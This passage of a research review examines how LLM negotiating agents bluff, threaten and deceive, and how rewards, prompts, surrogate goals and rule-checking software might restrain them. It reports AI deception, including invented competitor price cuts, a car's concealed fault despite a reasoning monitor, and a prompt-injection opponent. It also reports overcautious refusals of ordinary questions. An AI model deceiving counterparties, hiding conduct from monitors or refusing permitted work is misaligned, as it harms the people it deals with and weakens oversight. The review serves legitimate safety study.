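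Checking claims against the speaker's true limit avoids this problem. A developer who trains a model in simulation knows that limit, so a program can extract the price from "I can't go above $68" and compare the two numbers. This doesn't require penalising honest statements or judging tone, but it covers only explicit claims about limits. In a game described by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a rice seller that could accept $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a "fair price", which a simple comparison would not flag. The misleading claims made by their untrained models were rarely outright lies. A judge given both sides' true limits can mark down such conduct, though the salt example suggests that it may also penalise a tough price.

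A program could also check whether a negotiator improves on an offer that it called final. This check would miss bluffs that succeed, because a buyer whose false final offer is accepted never needs to make another. It would also flag negotiators that honestly changed their minds or forgot their earlier offers. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied pairs of models that shared a pool of resources. A judge found that a player had broken a public commitment without warning in 17% of rounds. The players' private notes suggest that some had forgotten what they had proposed.

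The same study has one of the few detectors built for threats, a judge that looked for threats, ultimatums and coercive pressure. If the two players together claimed more of a resource than the pool held, both got nothing, so either could harm the other. A player might, for example, warn that it would take all the stone and ruin the round for both unless its partner left the stone alone. The judge was told not to count firm preferences, neutral warnings about the rules or plain refusals. It flagged 68 of 2,880 rounds (2.4%). Strict threats must be rarer still, because this count includes ultimatums.

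The sample of 40 rounds used to check the judge against human labels is too small to show whether the judge could safely control a penalty. Agreement was 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, but one side had marked only two rounds and the other three, and they disagreed on one. If that was a false alarm by the judge, its false-alarm rate would be 1 in 38. At that rate it would raise about 75 false flags in 2,880 rounds, which is more than all the flags it actually raised.

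### Penalising false beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment as a training signal. In their task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. The house has five features, such as a garage or a quiet neighbourhood, and the seller can tell the truth about each one, lie about it or leave it out. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 9,700 conversations and tested it on 2,400 others. They compared imitation with several kinds of reinforcement learning, including PPO, an earlier algorithm related to GRPO, and KTO, which learns from examples marked as good or bad.

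| Model | Success at the task (0 to 1) | Belief misalignment (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard assistant version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarded for task success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarded for both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarded for less deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper's headline figure, a 77.6% reduction in deception, compares the PPO model with the standard assistant version. The reduction is 74% when measured from the PPO model's own starting point. Task success fell by 23%, although the paper says training involved no significant sacrifice in performance.

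Something about the training other than honesty may have caused that fall, because the KTO model rewarded only for task success lost just as much performance. A PPO model trained only for task success would help separate the two effects, but the table doesn't include one. Imitating filtered conversations looks like the better option, since it cut belief misalignment by 40% with no measured loss in performance.

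The paper describes a reward that combines success with a penalty for deception, but the labels in its results suggest that the PPO model was trained only to reduce deception. If so, the result does not show how large a penalty is needed to outweigh a profit motive. The seller could also have lowered its deception score by saying less, since a buyer who learns nothing forms no new false beliefs.

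This was a persuasion task, with no price to settle or surplus to divide. Abdulhai and colleagues tested models on Deal or No Deal but did not train them on it, so the experiment did not measure the deal rate, surplus share or joint surplus that a more honest negotiator would achieve.

### Rewarding good manners

*GENTEEL-NEGOTIATOR* (Priya, Chigrupaatii and colleagues, 2025) describes a Llama model trained to negotiate politely over travel packages and electronics. Its reward added up scores for politeness, coherence, variety and the use of suitable negotiating strategies, such as gradual concessions. One politeness term favoured replies at least as courteous as the customer's last message, and it carried the most weight early in the conversation. No term depended on the final price or on whether a deal closed.

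The researchers compared the new system with the same Llama model after ordinary fine-tuning. The new system's dialogue politeness score was 0.71 for travel and 0.87 for electronics, compared with 0.68 and 0.73 for the fine-tuned model. Human raters scored its bargaining 4.6 out of 5 for both products, compared with 3.2 for travel and 3.3 for electronics, and found its outcomes fairer. The new system also had a different architecture, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement. The politeness classifier behind the reward was right only about 70% of the time.

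Priya and colleagues did not count ultimatums, bluffs or threats, or report deal rates or surplus shares, so their results can't show whether politeness training removes hard tactics. It might not, since a buyer with $100 would still score well for politeness if it said, "I'm so sorry, but $68 really is all I have."

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, trained an agent to negotiate lower room prices with real hotel managers for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform. The main part of its reward comes from a model trained on human preferences between replies. A judge model and keyword rules then adjust that score. The judge deducts 5 points for internal jargon, 20 for offering services outside the agent's job and 30 for treating silence as agreement. It also penalizes softness, deducting 5 points if the agent fails to press a calm manager for a lower price.

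These deductions are percentages, so a very persuasive reply can take a moderate penalty and remain the best choice. For example, a total deduction of 30 points lowers a preference-model score of 10 to 7, which still beats a reply that scored 6 and had no deductions. A positive score never falls below zero, however many points the judge deducts. Zeng and colleagues add rules or edit the judge's instructions when they see the agent exploiting a gap.

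One published reply shows such a gap. According to the agent's instructions, it knows only the target and current prices for the rooms under discussion and must not make up prices, such as a neighbouring hotel's exact rate. Yet the trained agent told a hotel for computer gamers that "several nearby e-sports hotels have already lowered prices", and the paper presents this as an improvement on the human-written answer. The researchers removed confidential details from the instructions before publishing them, so the agent may have had evidence for its claim. If it had none, it replaced a prohibited kind of bluff with a vaguer one. The human preference data may have encouraged this, because in one published example the preferred reply also said that nearby hotels were cutting prices.

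In a test on 9,653 real conversations, the agent reached an agreed price for 25.3% of its requests, compared with 19.3% for the platform's older dialogue system. The two systems differ in so many ways that this comparison is little evidence of what the penalties did. Zeng and colleagues do not report how often the agent bluffed before and after training, or how the gains were split.

### Counting the other side's gain

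Another kind of reward, like the one Liao and colleagues used, adds λ times the other side's gain to the model's own and needs no detector. For the $100 buyer, an even split gives a reward of 0.5 + 0.5λ, while the hard line gives 0.75 × (0.8 + 0.2λ), or 0.6 + 0.15λ. The even split is better once λ exceeds about 0.29, which is the ratio of the $4 the buyer gains by taking the hard line to the $14 the seller loses. This reward depends only on the deal, so the model can't raise it just by wording a hard line politely.

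When λ is 0.3, the buyer's reward still rises as the price falls, but when λ is 1, the price no longer affects its reward, so it would accept $99 as readily as $61. Few users would want such an agent, especially against a seller that maximized only its own payoff.

This reward also does little to discourage lies that don't prevent deals. If a bluff gets the buyer a price of $72 every time, the buyer earns 0.7 + 0.3λ, which is more than it would earn from an even split for any λ below 1. A joint-surplus reward can therefore reduce deadlock without removing successful deception.

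*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023) trained a model to negotiate the division of books, balls and hats, and included the partner's result in the reward to teach the model to concede as well as demand. The paper also tried training the model against a particular kind of partner, so that it learned to concede without an explicit reward for doing so.

*INA* (2023) aimed for "win-win" deals. One part of its reward encouraged the agent to reject deals in which one side would lose. Another part was larger when the final price was higher relative to the agent's opening price. This second part rewards a seller for holding firm on price, so it can conflict with the first.

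Developers can also add to the deterrent of a lost deal by penalizing failure. If the penalty for no deal is c, the hard-line buyer averages 0.6 − 0.25c, and the even split becomes better when c exceeds 0.4. The penalty of −1 in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) would be enough in this example, but the −0.3 that Tabacof and Joglekar used would not. However, an agent trained with a larger penalty will also accept worse terms.

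### The missing experiment

None of the studies discussed here trained a negotiator with a penalty for ultimatums or threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) addresses threats from the side of the agent that receives them. A surrogate goal is something extra that an agent treats as worth protecting, so that a threatener can target it instead of something the agent's user really values. This could limit the damage if a threat is carried out, but it doesn't reduce the other side's incentive to make threats.

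Researchers could test a penalty on ultimatums in Hua and colleagues' Craigslist game, where firm language became much more common once the model began training for profit. The buyer would need a hard spending limit that varied between games, so that some of its final offers were true. Starting from the same model, they could train three versions:

- one for profit alone
- one for profit minus a penalty for every final offer, true or false
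- one for profit minus a penalty only when a claim contradicts the buyer's real limit

Each version would need several training runs, since the results of a single run could differ by chance. The size of the penalty should also vary, to test whether the tactic disappears near the threshold the formula predicts.

Testing a penalty on threats would require a separate game in which the model can carry them out, for example by leaving the bad review described earlier. The model would also need to make some threats already, so that the penalty has something to discourage.

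The final test should use new opponents and a different detector from the one used in training. Opponents that respond only to prices would not be enough, because the negotiator's wording could not improve its result against them. Zhang and colleagues' simulated counterparts, including the one that plays hardball, could still provide a separate check on the offers. Human readers should check many flagged messages as well as a random sample, because the random sample might contain only two or three threats.

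If false final offers disappeared and the buyer's average gain stayed the same, the bluffs would have earned nothing. If the gain fell, the difference would show how much the buyer lost by not bluffing in that game. If the training detector found fewer bluffs but the second detector and the human readers did not, the model would have changed only its wording. The researchers would also need to compare opening offers, deal rates and joint surplus, in case the model replaced its ultimatums with more extreme prices.

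## Can system prompts and bargaining rules restrain these tactics?

Only a developer who trains the model can add a penalty to its reward. A company that uses a finished model can give it instructions, change how it handles threats, or make it negotiate through software that checks each move. Instructions are the easiest of these to add. None of the studies discussed here compared a neutral bargaining prompt with one that forbids lies, pressure or ultimatums, and the closest evidence comes from sales.

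### Telling a seller to stay truthful

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, write one-paragraph sales pitches for electronics from Amazon. Their prompt was to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personas, each of whom compared two pitches and chose one.

El and Zou trained the models either to imitate the pitches that most customers preferred or to do that and also predict the customers' comments. They then tested each model on 1,024 new products and used GPT-4o to check the pitches for misrepresentation.

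| Model | Learned from | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. When GPT-4o checked the untrained Llama's pitches three times, the share it found misleading ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so the rise could easily be noise.

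The result was clearer with a second set of customers, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. After training on pitches and comments, Llama won 57.1% of comparisons, and the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. Qwen won 57.8% after the same training, but its share of misleading pitches barely changed, so a model can become more persuasive without becoming much more deceptive.

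Both before and after training, the prompt included an instruction to stay truthful, but it did not prevent every false claim. One trained model advertised a watch case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the description named no material. El and Zou did not test a version without the instruction, so they cannot say how much it helped, and it may have prevented many more false claims than the models made.

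### What honesty might cost

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) had an agent, also Llama-3.1-8B, spend three rounds trying to sell a product with known faults to a simulated buyer. They gave the agent different personalities through its prompt and scored each conversation for honesty and sales. Among the best combinations of the two scores that prompting achieved, higher honesty came with lower sales.

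They then tried changing the model's internal activations. They recorded these on 200 pairs of prompts, one asking for the truth and the other for a lie, and found the direction that best separated the two. Shifting the activations towards honesty during the sales conversation generally reduced sales, but by less than prompting did for the same honesty score, so some of the sales lost through prompting may be avoidable. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually lack. It also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 61% to just under 60%.

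Sales scores don't measure surplus share, so the best available guide for bargaining is the small correlation that Zhu and colleagues found between lying and surplus share. Even if the lies caused the better results, a negotiator would lose little by being honest.

Other simple changes to the prompt have mixed results. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that several families of models were more honest in moral dilemmas when they reasoned before answering, even though honesty had a downside. In bargaining, however, a model can use its reasoning to plan a bluff. When Ying and colleagues warned bidders about their reputation, the bidders lied in fewer turns but made more false claims overall. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) told a model selling a used car that a monitor might read its reasoning. The model closed fewer deals but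 concealed the car's fault as often as before.

### Telling a negotiator to be fair

Telling an agent to be fair is different from telling it to be friendly. Some of the warm agents that did well in the MIT competition used warmth to extract more from the other side.

Instructing one negotiator to be fair can make the other side's bluffs more profitable, because the fair price depends on both sides' limits. If a buyer willing to pay up to $100 is told to split the surplus evenly with a seller willing to accept as little as $60, the buyer has to find out her limit. If she falsely says that she can't accept less than $90, a price of $95 looks fair, and the buyer keeps $5 of the $40 surplus.

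When there are several goods, an even split can also waste value. Suppose two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. One gets 2 points for each unit of A and 1 for each unit of B, and the other has the reverse preferences. If they split both goods equally, they earn 300 points together. If each takes all of the good it prefers, they earn 400.

### Redirecting a threat

A surrogate goal protects an agent's user from threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can make his agent treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as equally bad. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat would cost her the same to carry out and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses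 and she carries it out, Bob is unharmed.

Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $600, the advertisements would cost him $1,000, and his agent gives in 40% of the time. If Alice always carries out her threat after a refusal, the threat to advertise costs Bob an average of

0.4 × $600 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $840

The threat to burn money costs him only 0.4 × $600 = $240. Alice does equally well with either, so she has as much reason to make threats as before.

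The arrangement also relies on Alice choosing the harmless threat. She has to believe that the agent cares about the burnt money, and if it reacts to both threats identically, she has no reason to switch. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent a little less willing to give in to the original threat. But if Alice doesn't understand the arrangement and threatens to advertise anyway, the agent will refuse more often than Bob would have wanted. The experiment tested only the version in which the agent treats both threats the same.

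### Can a model follow a surrogate goal?

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner pays for a directory listing. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The researchers sampled 20 answers for each scenario and measured how closely the model's rate of giving in to surrogate threats matched the original model's rate of giving in to ordinary ones.

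They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. In one, a bush fire approaches a house with cash inside. A good method should leave the model's decisions in these scenarios unchanged. The last column shows roughly how much the model's probability of acting to save the money changed.

| Method | How it works | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change when there was no threat |
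|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | One prompt explains the surrogate goal | Much the worst | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | The model learns to answer surrogate threats as it would ordinary ones | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step scaffolding | Separate prompts detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one and answer that | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

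Scaffolding here means code that calls the model several times. In the last step, the model receives only the ordinary threat, so it can't refuse on the grounds that burning money would not hurt its user. If the first step finds no surrogate threat, the model receives the original text and answers normally, which is why the side effects are small.

The simple prompt also changed how models responded to ordinary threats. It sharply lowered some of Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, mostly because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's scores did not fall similarly, and fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on scores. Overall, the results favour scaffolding, though with GPT-3.5 it produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model often refused to translate the threat.

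These models are old, and the experiment let them only give in or refuse. A real negotiator could also make a counteroffer or prepare for the attack, and it is often unclear what the equivalent response to a surrogate threat would be. The researchers also needed careful instructions to get sensible behaviour. In early trials, some models never gave in, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. No threatener took part, so the experiment does not show whether another agent would switch to the harmless surrogate threat.

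### Software that checks each move

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) put checking software between the negotiators. They designed it for Agent2Agent, a standard introduced by Google that lets AI agents delegate tasks to each other and negotiate. The standard covers how agents exchange messages but not whether the resulting deal is sensible.

In Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining protocol, an agent can make an offer, accept one or leave. The software returns a message to its sender if the message breaks a firm rule, for example by arriving out of turn or changing the deadline. It delivers but flags offers that might be mistakes, such as one that is worse for the sender than its previous offer. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that the software can't detect manipulative wording in a message that follows the format.

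They tested the protocol on the division of goods A and B described above, with two Llama models and 30 negotiations per condition. Efficiency is the two sides' combined points divided by the 400 available.

| Model | Rules | Deal rate | Average efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| | Protocol, no checks | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
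| | Protocol with checks | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| | Protocol, no checks | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| | Protocol with checks | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

The protocol probably did little to raise the deal rate. Free conversation failed to produce a deal only two or three times in 30, and Albayaydh and Zhao found that two of the smaller model's three failures were agreements their software had missed. The clearest gain in efficiency came from giving Llama 4 Scout the protocol, before any checks were added. Adding the checks made no clear difference to either model's average efficiency, but it made the smaller model's results more consistent. Albayaydh and Zhao report this effect in both models, though the change for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be due to chance.

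These results do not measure hard-line tactics. If one agent took everything, the two would earn 300 points together, the same as with an even split, so both deals would score 0.75. The study does not report how the points were divided or count bluffs, ultimatums or threats.

Some of the rules might even help a hard-line negotiator. One requires an agent to give a reason if it worsens its own position twice in a row. People haggling over a price ordinarily make concessions like this, so the rule would require the side that is giving way to justify itself. Another says that the shares the two agents request in their latest offers can't add up to more than the whole. Taken literally, this rule would let an agent that opened by asking for 90% of a good limit its opponent to asking for 10%. The paper omits the code for this check, so it is unclear whether the experiment enforced the rule this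 way.

### Rules that remove the reason to lie

Albayaydh and Zhao also tested an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at 90, facing a rival bid of 65, pays 65 whether it bids 70 or 90. Bidding below its true value can't lower the price it pays and might make it lose the item, so its best strategy is to bid its true value.

The item went to the right bidder in all 30 auctions with each model. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. A rule that makes honest bidding optimal does not guarantee that a model will bid honestly, although the inaccurate bids did no harm here. The bargaining protocol does not make honesty optimal, and a buyer can still gain by understating its limit.

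A platform could instead prevent false final offers by holding agents to them. None of the studies discussed here tested this, but the example of the $100 buyer shows a possible problem. Suppose the buyer calls $68 its final offer, 75% of sellers accept, and the buyer settles with the rest at $80. The buyer earns $29 on average and the seller earns $11. If the platform ends the talks whenever a seller refuses a final offer, the buyer earns $24 and the seller $6. Sellers might accept more often once they know the offer is final, but even if they all did, they would earn only $8 each. The rule therefore leaves sellers worse off unless it deters the buyer from making the ultimatum at all.

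A simpler rule would block any deal beyond an agent's own limit. In the study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, this rule alone would have stopped the self-play buyer from paying 33 cents more for a bag of salt than it was worth to the buyer. Liu and colleagues gave their seller this protection, and the trained buyer still took 84% of the surplus, so the rule prevents losses but not one-sided deals.

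### What each restraint can reach

| Restraint | The agent's wording | The effect of threats | The agent's offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty or fairness instruction | Can discourage lies and pressure, if the model complies | Can tell the agent not to make them | Can ask for a fair price |
| Surrogate goal | No effect | Reduces the harm to the target if the threat is carried out | No effect |
| Rules enforced by software | Can limit the types of message, but not detect a well-formed lie | Can block harmful actions on the platform | Can block prohibited prices or moves |

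Software can sometimes remove a threat completely. If a shopping platform accepts reviews only after a purchase, a buyer can't threaten to post one if the sale falls through. But the platform can't stop a customer from threatening to cancel orders placed elsewhere. Adding an action can also help. In Manager Coercion Bench, an option to report failure nearly eliminated false reports, though it did not reduce the threats.

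System prompt instructions can address more kinds of behaviour than other restraints, but nothing forces a model to follow them. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes rules in a prompt as "Pretty Please" requests, which can guide a model's behaviour but not guarantee it. An opponent may also be able to override these instructions with a prompt injection, which the "Inject+Voss" agent used in the MIT competition.

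*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompt instruction with enforced rules, though it studied collusion rather than bargaining. Pairs of models ran competing firms that each chose how much of two products to make. Without restraints, 50% of the runs ended in severe collusion, with the firms dividing the products between them. Banning collusion in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. When software monitored the market and responded to signs of collusion with warnings, then fines, then suspension, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

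The fines changed what the firms earned, so this system works more like the penalties in the previous section than like a check on message format. Detection was also easier than it would be on a haggling platform, because the software could identify collusion from the quantities each firm produced, whatever the firms wrote. A haggling platform would need to know each side's limit to catch bluffs. It could ask both sides to register their limits privately before they start, but a buyer who planned to bluff could register a false one.
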